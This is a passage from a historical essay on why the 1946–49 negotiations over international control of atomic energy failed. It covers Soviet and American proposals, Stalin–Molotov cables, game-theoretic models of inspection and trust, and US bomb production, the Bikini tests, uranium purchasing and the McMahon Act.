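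Gromyko's *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons* (1946) was three pages long. Countries that joined would promise never to use atomic weapons and to ban making or storing them. They would destroy every bomb they had, finished or unfinished, within three months of the treaty coming into force. Breaking these promises would be a grave international crime, and each country would have six months to pass laws that punished violations severely. The treaty would take effect only after the Security Council approved it and all five permanent members ratified it.

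Only the United States had atomic bombs to destroy. Zaidi and Dafoe put its stock at around seven in January 1946, a figure so secret that one group of American war planners assumed there were 196. The draft appealed to Moscow because it would remove an immediate threat without letting foreigners into Soviet factories. Gromyko suggested two committees under the Security Council, one to organise exchanges of scientific information and the other to see that countries kept the agreement. He did not explain how the second committee would detect violations, and its work would be subject to the veto.

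In July Gromyko repeated that nations should punish violators within their own borders, according to the newspaper report *Soviet's Proposal*. National courts could deal with a smuggler or a disobedient general, but not with a government that was building the bomb. The timing was also odd, because the United States would have to destroy its bombs three months before countries had to pass any penalties.

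The United States would have given up less under the draft than this suggests. The draft banned weapons but did not close the plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford. If the treaty had collapsed openly after a year, American engineers could have rebuilt a small arsenal long before Soviet engineers built their first bomb. The main danger for Americans was secret cheating, because nobody outside the Soviet government could have checked what it was doing, whereas a president who hid a few bombs would have had to keep them from Congress, the press and thousands of employees.

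Gromyko answered that the Americans made too much of inspection. He said in August that no inspection could guarantee peace and that only cooperation among nations could guarantee control. The Greymouth Evening Star's *Atomic Energy* (1946) also reports his complaint that no country had the right to tell others to accept its plan or go without a convention. This complaint was fair, although his own delegation was just as stubborn about the ban.

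He developed the argument more fully two years later, in the UN Security Council's *Three Hundred and Twenty-First Meeting* (1948). He said governments must decide what control is for before they control anything. In his view, its only purpose could be to enforce a ban on atomic weapons, so inspection without a ban would be meaningless. When critics objected that a country might break the ban, he replied that the same was true of every international agreement.

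The first of these arguments shows that a treaty has to contain a ban, and the Americans had already accepted that theirs would outlaw the bomb. It does not show that the ban must take effect before anyone can check it. The reply about other agreements is true but not very reassuring, because a country that gives up its atomic bombs while its neighbour secretly builds some could lose its cities, a far greater loss than it would suffer if the neighbour cheated on a fishing treaty.

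### The Stalin–Molotov cables

By the autumn of 1946 at least one Soviet adviser thought his side was losing the argument. On 12 October the physicist Dmitri Skobeltsyn wrote to Vyacheslav Molotov, the foreign minister, and Lavrentiy Beria, who oversaw the Soviet bomb project. He complained that the Soviet delegation was conducting a "passive defense" and appeared to oppose the whole idea of verification. The historian David Holloway describes the letter in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, an introduction to cables that Stalin and Molotov exchanged over the following weeks.

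Stalin told an American journalist on 28 October that strict international control was necessary. American officials expected a mild speech from Molotov at the General Assembly the next day, as he had sounded friendly since arriving in New York. But according to the UN General Assembly's *Forty-second Plenary Meeting* (1946), he said the Baruch Plan showed "a certain amount of egoism". He argued that the plan demanded early control over atomic production everywhere while protecting the American monopoly in a veiled form. He also warned that one side's atomic bombs might meet "atomic bombs and something else" from the other side.

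Molotov spent much of the speech on the veto. He argued that without it, a group of states led by the strongest power could dominate whichever powers were in the minority. Pettit has a similar worry about international agencies. The argument was at odds with the Soviet government's own conduct, since it was then imposing its will on Eastern Europe, but it fairly described how United Nations votes tended to turn out.

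He also repeated Stalin's view that the American monopoly was a threat, but that it could not last long and the world would prohibit the use of the bomb. A government that felt sure the monopoly would soon end had less reason to make sacrifices for a ban.

Molotov privately reported to Stalin on 7 November, in *Cable No. 198, Molotov to Druzhkov [Stalin]* (1946), that the American press was attacking the Soviet plan because it contained no international control. He suggested adding permanent control within the Security Council system, with special inspection bodies. Stalin agreed two days later in *Incoming Cable No. 2030, Druzhkov [Stalin] to Cde. Molotov* (1946). He wanted control of the atomic ban to be permanent, but control of general disarmament to end once countries had reduced their forces, because control after that was "not to our advantage". He preferred to attach an American text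 on inspection to the Soviet proposal and present the result as a joint Russian-American proposal.

Later that month Molotov proposed two control commissions, a temporary one for general disarmament and a permanent one for atomic weapons. In *Cable Nos. 423-424, Molotov to Cde. Druzhkov [Stalin]* (1946), he suggested leaving out the words showing that the first commission was temporary, since they would make the Soviet position easier to criticise. Stalin agreed. On 3 December, in *Incoming Cable No. 2209, Druzhkov [Stalin] to Cde. Molotov* (1946), Stalin advised against proposing a deadline for countries to report on their armed forces. He thought the other governments would see through it, and he did not want to give "the partners an easy victory".

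The concealment concerned conventional forces, so it does not prove bad faith about atomic weapons. On those, Stalin told Molotov, his foreign minister, in a secret cable that inspection "can and should be constant". He had no audience to impress, so this is some evidence that he could accept the idea. But the cable doesn't show whether he had thought about what inspectors would be allowed to see, and Molotov mentioned only that the delegation would need more specific proposals if the point went through.

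In *Cable No. 641, Dekanozov to Cde. Stalin* (1946), Deputy Foreign Minister Dekanozov reported that the American ambassador, Walter Bedell Smith, wanted to tell Stalin in person what Truman thought about atomic control. Smith said that Truman attached great importance to it. This is slight evidence against the view that Truman had lost interest by the middle of the year, though an ambassador would almost certainly have said the same either way.

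In early December Molotov accepted an American draft on disarmament as a basis for discussion and agreed that the veto would not apply to the work of inspectors. This looked like a breakthrough for a few days, but on 8 December the Australian Delegation to the United Nations (1946) reported that Molotov's deputy, Andrei Vyshinsky, seemed to have instructions to concede nothing more. Vyshinsky kept repeating that inspectors would follow rules drawn up by the Security Council. Moscow could therefore have blocked inspections by vetoing the rules, even without a veto over particular inspections.

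The General Assembly unanimously passed a resolution on 14 December that used much of Molotov's wording. It asked the Security Council to speed up work on conventions that would both prohibit atomic weapons and set up inspection. Everyone could vote for it because it left the order of these steps open. The Australian Delegation understood it to mean that control had to begin together with the ban, and complained that its allies favoured "ambiguous and plausible compromises". Gromyko soon cited the same resolution as a reason to adopt the ban at once.

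### The vote in the Commission and the end of the talks

Meanwhile, Baruch wanted the UNAEC to take a position before the end of the year. On 5 December he submitted a text for its first report, which Gromyko sent to Moscow in his *Telegram, Gromyko to Cde. Dekanozov* (1946). In it, Baruch agreed that a treaty must outlaw atomic weapons and dispose of existing bombs, but argued that a ban alone could not protect countries that obeyed it. He therefore wanted a single treaty that would both impose the ban and create an international authority. The authority's staff would be free to enter and inspect sites, and no permanent member could use its veto to protect a violator.

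The UNAEC approved the report at the end of December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Zaidi and Dafoe place the vote in the Security Council, but it took place in the Commission, where nobody had a veto. The Soviet Union therefore did not veto the Baruch Plan that month, though people often say it did. It could still block any later treaty, so the vote brought an agreement no closer.

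When the Council discussed the report in February, Gromyko called the American proposals one-sided and said they postponed a ban indefinitely. "Eight months have been lost," he complained, according to the UN Security Council's *Hundred and Sixth Meeting* (1947). He wanted governments to sign the ban while they continued working on inspection, which would inevitably take time. This worried the Americans, because they would have to rely on a Soviet promise until inspection was arranged.

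In June 1947 the Soviet delegation finally described the inspections it proposed. An international commission would periodically visit mines and atomic plants, check their records, weigh and analyse their materials, and carry out special inspections when it suspected a violation. Countries would keep their own atomic industries and do any peaceful research they liked. This was an advance on the draft of the previous June, but it was roughly the kind of inspection that the Acheson–Lilienthal consultants had rejected.

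| | Soviet draft, June 1946 | UNAEC report, December 1946 | Soviet proposals, June 1947 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the United States gives up | All its bombs within three months; it keeps its plants | Its bombs, in stages set by the treaty; control of its plants | All its bombs under the ban; it keeps its plants but admits inspectors |
| What others reveal | Nothing definite | Uranium and plants, to staff with free access | Mines and plants, to periodic and special inspections |
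| Who decides | The Security Council, with the veto | The UNAEC on stages; no veto to protect a violator | Inspectors recommend; the Security Council decides on punishment, with the veto |
| What others gain | An early end to the American arsenal | Peaceful uses and a later end to the American arsenal | An early end to the American arsenal, and national atomic industries |
| If it breaks down | The United States can rebuild, but may get no warning of secret bombs | The United States keeps its bombs until a late stage | The United States can rebuild and may get some warning |

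The negotiators made little progress after that. By the middle of 1947 Oppenheimer had lost hope and asked Frederick Osborn, Baruch's successor, to withdraw the United States from the talks. In a later speech to the UN General Assembly, a Soviet delegate said that his government would let the inspectors decide by majority vote. Soviet delegates also came to accept that a ban on atomic weapons and international control might begin at the same time. Even this would not have satisfied the United States, which would still have had to disarm first, because a few bombs can be destroyed quickly but an inspection system takes years to become reliable.

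Other proposals met the same obstacle. In 1948, Western governments took up a quota system for atomic production. A Soviet directive summarised in the Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* dismissed quotas as useless without a prohibition of atomic weapons. The UN General Assembly asked the six permanent members of the UNAEC to meet and see whether there was any basis for agreement. The Soviet delegation was still relying on its June 1947 proposals and a similar draft from February 1949. The UNAEC stopped work in the summer of 1949 without an agreement, and the first Soviet atomic test ended the American monopoly that August.

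### Who was to blame

Some writers blame the American offer. The British physicist Patrick Blackett argued in 1948 that the Soviet Union would have had to give up its secrecy, one of its few defences against American bombers, long before the United States gave up any bombs. The historian Barton Bernstein, writing in the 1970s, thought neither government was willing to run the risks an agreement required, though he was particularly critical of how little risk American officials were prepared to take.

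The terms support much of this criticism. Zaidi and Dafoe describe the order of steps as a "hidden U.S. veto", because the United States could leave halfway through and lose almost nothing. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), Boudreaux and colleagues draw the lesson for AI that a rival can't be expected to see a proposal as fair if it locks in one country's technological lead.

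But the unfairness of the American offer can't fully explain why no agreement was reached. If Moscow had objected mainly to the order of steps, Gromyko could have proposed a fairer order in June 1946. Instead, he proposed one that favored the Soviet Union just as heavily.

Other historians think that no offer would have worked because Stalin had already decided to build a bomb. He launched a crash programme in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke, so Baruch's terms cannot have caused it. Holloway quotes Gromyko, who recalled forty years later that Stalin "would not have given up the creation of his own atomic bomb". According to Zaidi and Dafoe, Campbell Craig and Sergey Radchenko add that Stalin did not much fear the bomb or an arms race. He expected to catch up or to compensate with larger conventional forces, and he saw scientific exchange mainly as a way to extract American knowledge.

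This explanation is the best supported, but it can be overstated. Stalin's crash programme shows that he wanted a bomb, but it does not prove that he would have refused every offer to stop. The United States was also making bombs during the negotiations, and few people take that as proof that it could never have agreed to stop. Gromyko was a loyal diplomat recalling events from long before, and in the same remark he said that Stalin understood Truman would not give up atomic weapons either. The cables do not discuss what Stalin would have wanted in exchange for his programme. Since nobody made him a serious offer, historians have to infer his answer from his character and general policy.

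There is still strong reason to think that a better offer would have failed too. Stalin disliked having foreigners of any kind in the Soviet Union, and every workable plan required him to let many of them into his most secret industry.

Zaidi and Dafoe draw heavily on *The Winning Weapon*, Gregg Herken's history of American atomic policy, to show how weak American support for control was. Groves told Congress in January 1946 that if there were going to be atomic weapons, "we must have the best, the biggest and the most". Historians largely conclude that Baruch's team thought its plan was the most the United States could safely offer, and that if Moscow refused it, the team was content to have no agreement and several more decades of American superiority.

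That preference depended on underestimating Soviet industry. Groves publicly compared the Soviet Union to an oxcart and the United States to an automobile. Zaidi and Dafoe credit Carl Shulman with calculating that the Soviet economy, though poor and devastated, produced roughly 14 times the cost of the Manhattan Project in 1946. A dictator willing to spend heavily could therefore afford a bomb. If American officials had expected to lose their monopoly in 1949, they might have thought harder in 1946 about what they could get in exchange for giving it up.

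Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the failure had several causes, each of which would probably have been enough on its own. They doubt that better-informed or better-organised policymaking would have led to an agreement. Success would have required a much larger change, such as fewer conflicts between the two countries in Europe and Asia, or equal military power. They also mention the historian Vladislav Zubok's speculation that if Stalin had died in the autumn of 1945, his successors might have been more accommodating. Jane Vaynman later argued that uncertainty caused by domestic upheaval, including a change of leader, can make arms control between adversaries possible, which gives Zubok's speculation a little support.

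Their judgement is convincing for the grand bargain of 1946, in which both countries would have handed their atomic industries to an international body, but less so for smaller agreements. Nobody tried a halt to bomb production in return for a limited exchange of information, which would not have required Stalin to abandon his programme or Truman to disarm.

The causes were also connected, as Zaidi and Dafoe point out. American officials lost interest in control partly because they could not see how to make it safe. Their support might have recovered if someone had found a safer arrangement. Counting weak support as a separate sufficient cause therefore makes the failure look slightly more inevitable than it was.

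### Why inspection could be dangerous

Control was hard to make safe, whatever the character of the governments involved, because inspections can expose a country to attack. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) note that arms races are expensive and that rivals could save money by agreeing to stay at the same relative strength. Fear of cheating does not fully explain why they don't, because a country that means to comply can prove it by allowing inspections. But an inspector checking a base for forbidden weapons may also learn how to attack it.

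An agreement therefore requires inspection that reveals enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting country would gain by attacking or racing ahead. If no level of inspection meets both conditions, no agreement is possible, even between governments that would both prefer one.

Coe and Vaynman express the first requirement as a formula. Suppose a country stays closed, so that its rival can detect secret weapons work only by spying. The country will keep an agreement not to arm if

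δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − V) − k

Here λ is the chance that one round of secret work produces the weapon, and τ is the chance that the rival detects work that has not yet succeeded. S is the value the agreement creates by avoiding an arms race or war. W is the value of the country's position with the new weapon, V is its value if the agreement collapses, and k is the cost of the work. The factor δ reduces the value of anything that comes later. The left side is the reward the country can expect to lose by cheating, and the right side is what it can expect to gain.

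A powerful weapon makes W large, so an agreement needs either a large reward or a high chance of detection, τ. In 1946 τ was low because American spies knew so little about the Soviet programme. Foreign inspectors could have raised it, but they would also have changed what each side could expect from a war. The uranium survey, for example, would have given American bomber crews better maps. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine any scheme that would have given the Americans enough information without seeming to threaten the existence of the Soviet state.

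The Acheson–Lilienthal consultants had proposed international ownership of the mines, which would have reduced how much inspectors had to see. But a survey of the whole country would still have been necessary, and that was what the Soviet Union had most reason to fear.

Coe and Vaynman find the same difficulty in other periods. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspection because it might expose British military weaknesses, while France would not trust German disarmament without it. The most successful agreement of those years limited large warships, which governments could count through ordinary spying. Most Cold War agreements likewise covered weapons that each side could monitor from outside. In the 1990s Iraq obstructed inspectors even when it had nothing to hide, because Saddam Hussein's government believed the United States would use the inspectors' findings to overthrow it.

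This evidence makes the theory a plausible account of 1946. The theory explains how two governments can fail to reach an agreement they both want, but it does not establish that Stalin and Truman wanted one. Coe and Vaynman's model also assumes that each side knows what the other stands to gain and lose, but American officials in 1946 were wrong by up to sixteen years about how long the Soviet Union would need to build a bomb.

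The theory does help explain the deadlock. An inspector's map is most dangerous in the hands of a country with atomic bombs, so the Soviet Union could have admitted inspectors more safely after the Americans had disarmed. But disarming would have been safer for the Americans once the inspectors had arrived, so each government wanted the other to take the risk of going first.

### How much trust an agreement needs

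A small calculation with invented numbers shows how the order of steps could prevent an agreement that both sides wanted.

Suppose a working agreement is worth 100 to each side and no agreement is worth 0. One side must make the first large concession, and it loses 300 if the other side then betrays it. The side that moves second loses only 100 if the first betrays it. Let p be the probability a side assigns to the other keeping its word.

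Signing is worthwhile for the side moving first if 100p − 300(1 − p) is greater than 0, which requires p to be above 75 per cent. The side moving second needs p to be above only 50 per cent, because its condition is that 100p − 100(1 − p) is greater than 0.

Now suppose that each side puts the chance at 60 per cent.

| Arrangement | Expected value for the Soviet Union | Expected value for the United States | Result |
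|---|---|---|---|
| The Soviet Union moves first | 60 − 120 = −60 | 60 − 40 = 20 | The Soviet Union refuses |
| The United States moves first | 60 − 40 = 20 | 60 − 120 = −60 | The United States refuses |
| Neither can lose more than 100 | 60 − 40 = 20 | 60 − 40 = 20 | Both sign |

The first row resembles Baruch's plan and the second resembles Gromyko's. In both cases the side proposing the plan can sincerely say it would sign, and the other side can sensibly refuse. In the third row, the two sides reach an agreement without trusting each other any more than before, because the consequences of a betrayal are the only thing that has changed in severity.

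Negotiators in 1946 could have reduced the possible losses by making the steps smaller and pairing them. The United States, for example, might have dismantled a few bombs each time the uranium surveyors finished another region. Coe and Vaynman's work suggests a limit to this method, because some information can't be divided safely. A country can't partly reveal the location of its only plutonium plant.

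The result also depends on the value of having no agreement, which was probably above 0 for both governments. Suppose that American officials expected decades of superiority and valued having no agreement at 50. Even with their possible loss cut to 100, they would need 100p − 100(1 − p) to exceed 50, which again means trust above 75 per cent. At 60 per cent they would refuse an agreement even though its possible gain and loss were equal. The same is true of Stalin if he was confident of having his own bomb within a few years.

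On this view, Blackett was objecting to how much the Soviets would lose if the Americans broke their word. Holloway and Herken mostly explain why each government thought it could do well without an agreement. Trust was also falling on both sides. Americans learned of a Soviet spy ring in February 1946, and disputes over Iran and Turkey made them more suspicious as the year went on. Moscow already resented Truman's decision to cut off wartime aid. Fairer terms would have helped with only the first of these problems, but they were worth trying because the order of steps was the only thing American negotiators could have changed in a week.

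### Whether an offer made to be refused is enough

Many of the people involved expected the American offer to fail. Some hoped to gain from its failure, because a Soviet refusal would satisfy public demand for an attempt at control and put the blame on Moscow. If the United States owed the world an offer of joint control, an offer made in this spirit may not have met that obligation.

Making an offer while expecting a refusal is not in itself dishonest. A government that waited until it expected agreement would hardly ever offer anything to an enemy. Someone who thinks that peace talks have a one in twenty chance of success should usually still hold them, because failed talks do little harm compared with a war. Oppenheimer had wanted to make Moscow an honourable proposal for roughly this reason.

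Under the law of debt, a debtor who offers the full sum without conditions has done what they can, even if the creditor refuses it. But they can't blame the creditor for the unpaid debt if they offered only half, or attached a condition the creditor had no duty to accept. This comparison only partly fits 1946, because nobody had agreed on what the United States owed, and Kennan and Pettit would have given very different answers.

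Two tests help show whether the possessor acted in good faith. The first is whether it would have carried out the bargain if the other side had unexpectedly accepted. The Americans would probably have passed, because their terms protected them so well in the early stages that they had little reason to back out, although the Senate might have refused to ratify the treaty. The second is whether the possessor could have made acceptance more likely without giving up much. The Americans did poorly on this test, because Baruch would not give way on the veto or on an early halt to production, though either concession would have sacrificed little.

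A defender of Baruch could reply that such concessions would have been pointless if Stalin was going to refuse anyway. But nobody in Washington knew that in June 1946, and historians with access to some of Stalin's cables can still only infer it. A government that is unsure whether an offer can succeed has a reason to improve it, and if it thinks the terms make no difference, it loses nothing by making them fair.

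According to Zaidi and Dafoe, historians believe that Moscow did not expect the United States to accept Gromyko's draft, and put it forward for propaganda and perhaps to learn more about the American programme. The Soviet Union had no atomic bombs, so it did not owe others what a possessor might owe them. But it had citizens to protect, and it could have offered in June 1946 the inspections it offered a year later. Stalin's government did worse than Truman's on the second test, because it asked for complete disarmament and at first offered almost nothing to make that safe.

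Neither government's insincerity excuses the other's. Showing that he had tried may well have been enough for Truman politically, and an argument like Kennan's would support his refusing to disarm after Moscow had turned him down. But on Goodin's argument, if the duty came from other people's vulnerability, it lasted as long as they were vulnerable, and the failed negotiation did not make anyone safer. Stalin could perhaps release the United States from what it owed his government, but not so easily from what it owed the people of Moscow and Leningrad, who had not been asked and still lived within range of the bomb.

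## American use of the monopoly while the offer stood

While the UNAEC debated the American plan, the American government went on making atomic bombs, tested two in the Pacific, and secretly bought as much of the world's uranium as it could. None of this broke a promise to the Soviet Union, because the plan would bind nobody until governments ratified it. The Soviet programme also continued, as Zaidi and Dafoe note. But foreign governments had little besides American conduct by which to judge whether the United States meant to give up the bomb.

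### Bomb production

The Department of Energy's 1994 fact sheet, *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile*, gives the official totals. Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons* lists higher figures.

| Year | Bombs built (official) | Bombs in stock (official) | Bombs in stock (Gartner) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| 1946 | 7 | 9 | 11 |
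| 1947 | 4 | 13 | 32 |
| 1948 | 43 | 50 | 110 |
| 1949 | 123 | 170 | 235 |

The official figures are probably the better guide, since they come from the government's own records, though the department warned that it might revise them. By either count, the United States built most of its early arsenal after the talks had stalled. Even the small totals for 1946 and 1947 slightly overstate how many bombs were ready for use. When the civilian Atomic Energy Commission reported to Truman in April 1947 on what it had taken over from the Army, the Commission probably had parts for about seven bombs, none of them fully assembled.

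This slow start was not a diplomatic gesture. Truman had said the country was still making bombs for "experimental purposes", according to the U.S. Naval Institute, and nobody ordered the factories to hold back. Output jumped in 1948 partly because Los Alamos had found designs that got much more explosive power from the same fissile material.

James Conant told the Council on Foreign Relations that the Russians were more likely to accept effective control "if we keep our strength and continue to produce atomic bombs", according to the National Security Archive's *Operation Crossroads 70 Years Later* (2016). A growing arsenal does give a government more to trade, but only if the other side believes it can stop the growth by agreeing, and Baruch's terms gave Moscow no date on which production would end. Stalin had also started his crash programme after seeing what the first bombs could do,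 so more bombs were at least as likely to speed up his programme as to make him sign.

The main American reason for not disarming before a treaty was military. The army was going home, and as Wu puts it, the United States tried to use its possession of the bomb as a surrogate for troops. A paper in the State Department's records added that no realistic inspection system yet in sight could stop a country with an atomic industry from making bombs. It still called for every effort to continue, because the alternative was an arms race and the United States, with its centralised industry, was the kind of country atomic weapons could hurt most. This position is respectable, and it explains why a government might sincerely want control and still refuse to give up its bombs first.

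Whether the United States could have stopped adding to its stock of bombs is less clear than the diplomatic record suggests. A halt throughout 1947 would have meant giving up only four bombs. But nine bombs, most of them unassembled, would hardly have stopped the Red Army, so a planner who relied on the bomb in place of troops had reason to want more. A halt that foreigners could check would also have revealed how few bombs there were, and American deterrence in 1946 rested largely on Soviet ignorance of the number.

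The government could have eased part of this difficulty by announcing a halt in assembly and leaving inspection for later, much as Bush and Groves had suggested in 1945. Moscow might not have believed an unverified announcement, but it would still have been better evidence of good faith than silence. The secrecy meant the United States got no credit abroad for having built so little.

### The Bikini tests

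On 1 July 1946, 17 days after Baruch's speech, an American bomber dropped a plutonium bomb over a fleet of old and captured warships at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. On 25 July the Navy set off a second bomb underwater. The operation, called Crossroads, involved more than 42,000 people and over 90 target ships.

The tests grew out of a quarrel between the American armed services. In August 1945 leaders of the Army Air Forces, who thought air power had made navies obsolete, proposed sinking Japanese ships with atomic bombs. The Navy accepted because it wanted to show that ships could survive. Truman approved the plan in January 1946, before the consultants had begun work on their report. The tests were therefore not designed as a threat to accompany Baruch's offer, though they came to look like one.

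American officials saw the problem in advance. Byrnes told the cabinet on 22 March that it would be very helpful for international relations if the test "could be postponed or never held at all", according to a reference article on *Operation Crossroads*. Truman postponed the first test from 15 May to 1 July, and the government told the public that the delay would let more members of Congress attend. The delay avoided a test a month before the UNAEC opened, but it arguably made the timing worse by putting both tests in the middle of the first round of talks.

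The Americans invited two observers to the test from each of the other countries on the UNAEC, including the Soviet Union. This was a real gesture of openness, although at least one American intelligence officer sailed with the observers, and the Soviets were likely targets. One of the Soviet observers, Simon Alexandrov, was in charge of uranium for the Soviet bomb project. He told an American scientist that the purpose of the test was "to frighten the Soviets", but that they were not afraid.

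In *The Atom Bomb visits Bikini*, Makhijani interprets the tests as a demonstration of what Baruch's punishments might look like. He overstates the plan when he writes that the United States could have punished anyone it thought was cheating, since Baruch wanted the United Nations to decide. But only the United States could have carried out an atomic punishment, and a Soviet official watching the first explosion could reasonably have made the same connection.

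The Americans had a reason to cancel the tests, since Oppenheimer told Truman that calculations and tests on models would produce better data. The Navy disagreed, and it did learn from the underwater test, which soaked the ships in radioactive water so thoroughly that crews had to give up cleaning them. Officials later dropped a third test because it had little military value and would use up a bomb that Los Alamos needed for its work on better weapons. They had been willing to proceed in July despite the damage to diplomacy, but they stopped when another test would have hindered the weapons programme, which is fairly strong evidence that they put the programme ahead of diplomacy.

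The 167 inhabitants of Bikini were the first people to lose something to the tests. In February the American military governor told them that they must leave "for the good of mankind", and in March the Navy moved them to an island where food and water ran short. They understood that they would go home, but later tests made the atoll virtually uninhabitable. Truman had called Americans trustees of the atomic bomb for all mankind, and in 1947 the United Nations made the United States the legal trustee of the Marshall Islands. The islanders were actual beneficiaries of an American trusteeship, but they had no means of holding the trustee to account.

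### Buying the world's uranium

In June 1944 the American and British governments set up the Combined Development Trust to buy uranium and thorium. Its chairman, General Groves, wanted to supply the bomb project and to keep ore from other countries, above all the Soviet Union, as the Nuclear Museum's *Combined Development Trust* (2014) explains. Its largest contract, with the company that mined uranium in the Belgian Congo, was for about 3.44 million pounds (1,560 tonnes) of uranium oxide, according to an exchange of letters in the State Department's *The Belgian Minister for Foreign Affairs*.

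The buying continued after the three governments called for international control. On 16 November 1945, the day after the Agreed Declaration, Truman, Attlee and Mackenzie King signed a private memorandum that kept the Trust in operation. The following month, Groves reported that the Trust's policy was to secure exclusive control of all deposits "wherever they might be situated", according to the State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee*. He asked the committee, which supervised the Trust, to restate this policy. Robert Patterson, the Secretary of War, saw no alternative, at least until the governments could reach a wider arrangement and obtain adequate assurance from other powers. Byrnes and Bush agreed.

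The Trust had come close to its goal. In *The Chairman of the Combined Development Trust (Groves) to the Chairman*, a letter dated 3 December, Groves (1945) estimated that the countries in the Trust's group controlled 97 per cent of uranium output from the countries then producing it, and about 65 per cent of the world's thorium. British officials had stopped the mining of thorium-bearing sands in the Indian state of Travancore while they negotiated for the sands. In Portugal, the Trust was seeking complete control of deposits large enough for another country to use in extensive experiments. Groves wanted the figures kept secret even from American citizens, who might try to profit from them.

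Patterson's proviso is the best defence of all this. The American plan would have put uranium under an international authority, and a government that had already bought most of it could have handed over the contracts in one step. Buying ore also kept it from countries that might have started bomb programmes before the authority existed. Paul-Henri Spaak, the Belgian premier, gave Communist critics roughly this answer. Time's *Atomic Age Pure Science* reported him as saying that Belgium would revise its agreement with the Allies to follow the UN's decision.

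But the secrecy is difficult to defend. The American plan asked the Soviet Union to begin by revealing its uranium and accepting that no nation should own such deposits. Meanwhile, two members of the UNAEC were trying to own nearly all of them and had not told the others how much they had acquired. They could have disclosed the Trust's holdings at the start of the talks and promised to transfer them. They would have lost some bargaining power with sellers but revealed nothing about how to make a bomb. Disclosure would also have made the uranium survey look like something both sides had to undergo.

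The policy did not achieve its main purpose. Groves told the committee that there was no evidence of high-grade ore in the Soviet Union. His letter said that the Soviet Union probably could not use its poorer deposits "unless costs of production are completely disregarded". Stalin did disregard the costs, and he also had access to mines in eastern Germany and Czechoslovakia, which his armies had occupied. Groves had identified the condition under which the Trust would fail, but his forecast of a twenty-year monopoly did not allow for it.

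### The McMahon Act and the wartime promises

Britain and Canada had more than general moral claims on the United States, because Roosevelt had made them promises. Arneson, in *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, a State Department memorandum, quotes the main ones:

- **Quebec, August 1943.** Britain and the United States would exchange research fully. They would settle the exchange of information about large plants case by case, as the need to finish the bomb quickly required. Britain left it to the president to decide what postwar commercial advantages would be fair.
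- **Hyde Park, September 1944.** Full collaboration for military and commercial purposes would continue after the defeat of Japan "unless and until terminated by joint agreement".
- **Washington, November 1945.** Truman, Attlee and King wanted "full and effective cooperation" among their three countries.

By early 1946 Britain had decided to build reactors that would make plutonium, and it asked for American engineering information. The Combined Policy Committee reached deadlock on 15 April. Attlee wrote to Truman that full cooperation could not mean less than a full exchange of information. Truman replied, as he recounts in *Control of Atomic Weapons*, that nobody had told him the November memorandum would oblige the United States to help build another country's plant, and that he would not have signed it if he had been told. He added that he did not want people to say that the three governments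 had arranged to equip Britain with an atomic plant the morning after announcing a plan for international control.

The United States had two conflicting duties. Keeping faith with Britain meant helping to create a second atomic power just as the United States was asking everyone else to give up national programmes. American officials also worried about putting plutonium reactors in a country so exposed to attack, and about having to register a new agreement with the United Nations under Article 102 of the UN Charter.

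Attlee's answer in June was better than Truman's objection. He pointed out that the three countries were still cooperating over uranium, and asked why they should stop pooling information. If helping Britain was inconsistent with the Agreed Declaration, so was the secret Anglo-American purchasing trust, which the leaders had renewed the morning after the Declaration. The United States was ending its obligation to share information while keeping the arrangement that brought it ore.

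On the documents, Truman was right about Quebec, where the promise about plants had been tied to winning the war. Hyde Park is much harder to reconcile with his position, since it covered the postwar years and said that only a joint agreement could end the collaboration. Canada did not press the point. *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of State (Acheson) to President Truman* (1946) reports that Attlee asked King to take a strong position, but King declined. The Canadian embassy replied only that Canada had given the Americans full information about its own work. An American official was permanently stationed at Canada's atomic plant at Chalk River.

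Congress then passed Senator Brien McMahon's bill, which Truman signed on 1 August 1946 as the Atomic Energy Act. The act put atomic energy under civilian control at home and barred sharing atomic information with other countries, with no exception for wartime partners. British scientists lost access to papers they had written only days before, according to a reference article on the *Quebec Agreement*.

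Most members of Congress did not know they were overriding a promise. Roosevelt had made both agreements in secret and never submitted them to the Senate, and the administration did not tell the congressional committee on atomic energy about the Quebec agreement until 12 May 1947. The committee was angry, mainly because the agreement gave Britain a say over when the United States could use the bomb. Churchill told Parliament that he had shown McMahon the text at the British Embassy in January 1952, more than five years after the Act passed (Hansard, 1954).

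Truman deserves more of the blame than he got from Attlee, who later put most of it on the Senate (Hansard, 1953). Truman had refused the British request in April, more than three months before he signed the Act, and he could have told the bill's sponsors about the agreements in confidence while they were drafting it. He would have had to reveal the British veto, and Congress might have repudiated the agreements at once. But because he relied on Congress not knowing about the agreements, its decision doesn't excuse him.

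The British government was resentful. In June 1947 the Foreign Secretary, Ernest Bevin, told the American ambassador that people in London felt the Americans had not observed the Quebec and Hyde Park arrangements (Douglas (1947), in *The Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Douglas) to the Secretary of State*). By then Britain was building its own bomb. A small group of ministers had secretly decided to do so on 8 January 1947, little more than a week after the British delegate voted for the American plan at the UNAEC. Britain tested its bomb in October 1952.

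The article on the Quebec Agreement overstates the Act's role when it says the Act led directly to this decision, because Britain had already chosen to build plutonium reactors for possible military use. According to DFAT's *Minutes of Meeting of Prime Ministers* (1946), Attlee also told other Commonwealth leaders that he doubted international inspectors could control atomic energy. Ministers wanted Britain to remain a great power and feared that the Americans would withdraw from Europe again. The Act confirmed that fear and removed the one thing that might have persuaded them to rely on American weapons.

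Britain still had uranium to trade. Under an arrangement of July 1946 it received half of all new supplies, far more than it could use, while the American programme was running short. In January 1948 the United States, Britain and Canada made a new agreement. The United States got most of the available ore, and the Quebec Agreement lapsed, so the Americans no longer needed British consent to use the bomb. In return, Britain got information in nine limited areas, a small part of what it thought the Americans already owed it.

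The quarrel could have reassured Soviet leaders, because the United States had refused to help a second Western country build atomic plants. But it could also have made them distrust American promises. The United States had dropped a written promise to its closest ally once it became inconvenient, and the Baruch Plan would have required the Soviets to rely on an American promise to disarm several years later.

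### Russell, Burnham and Eliot
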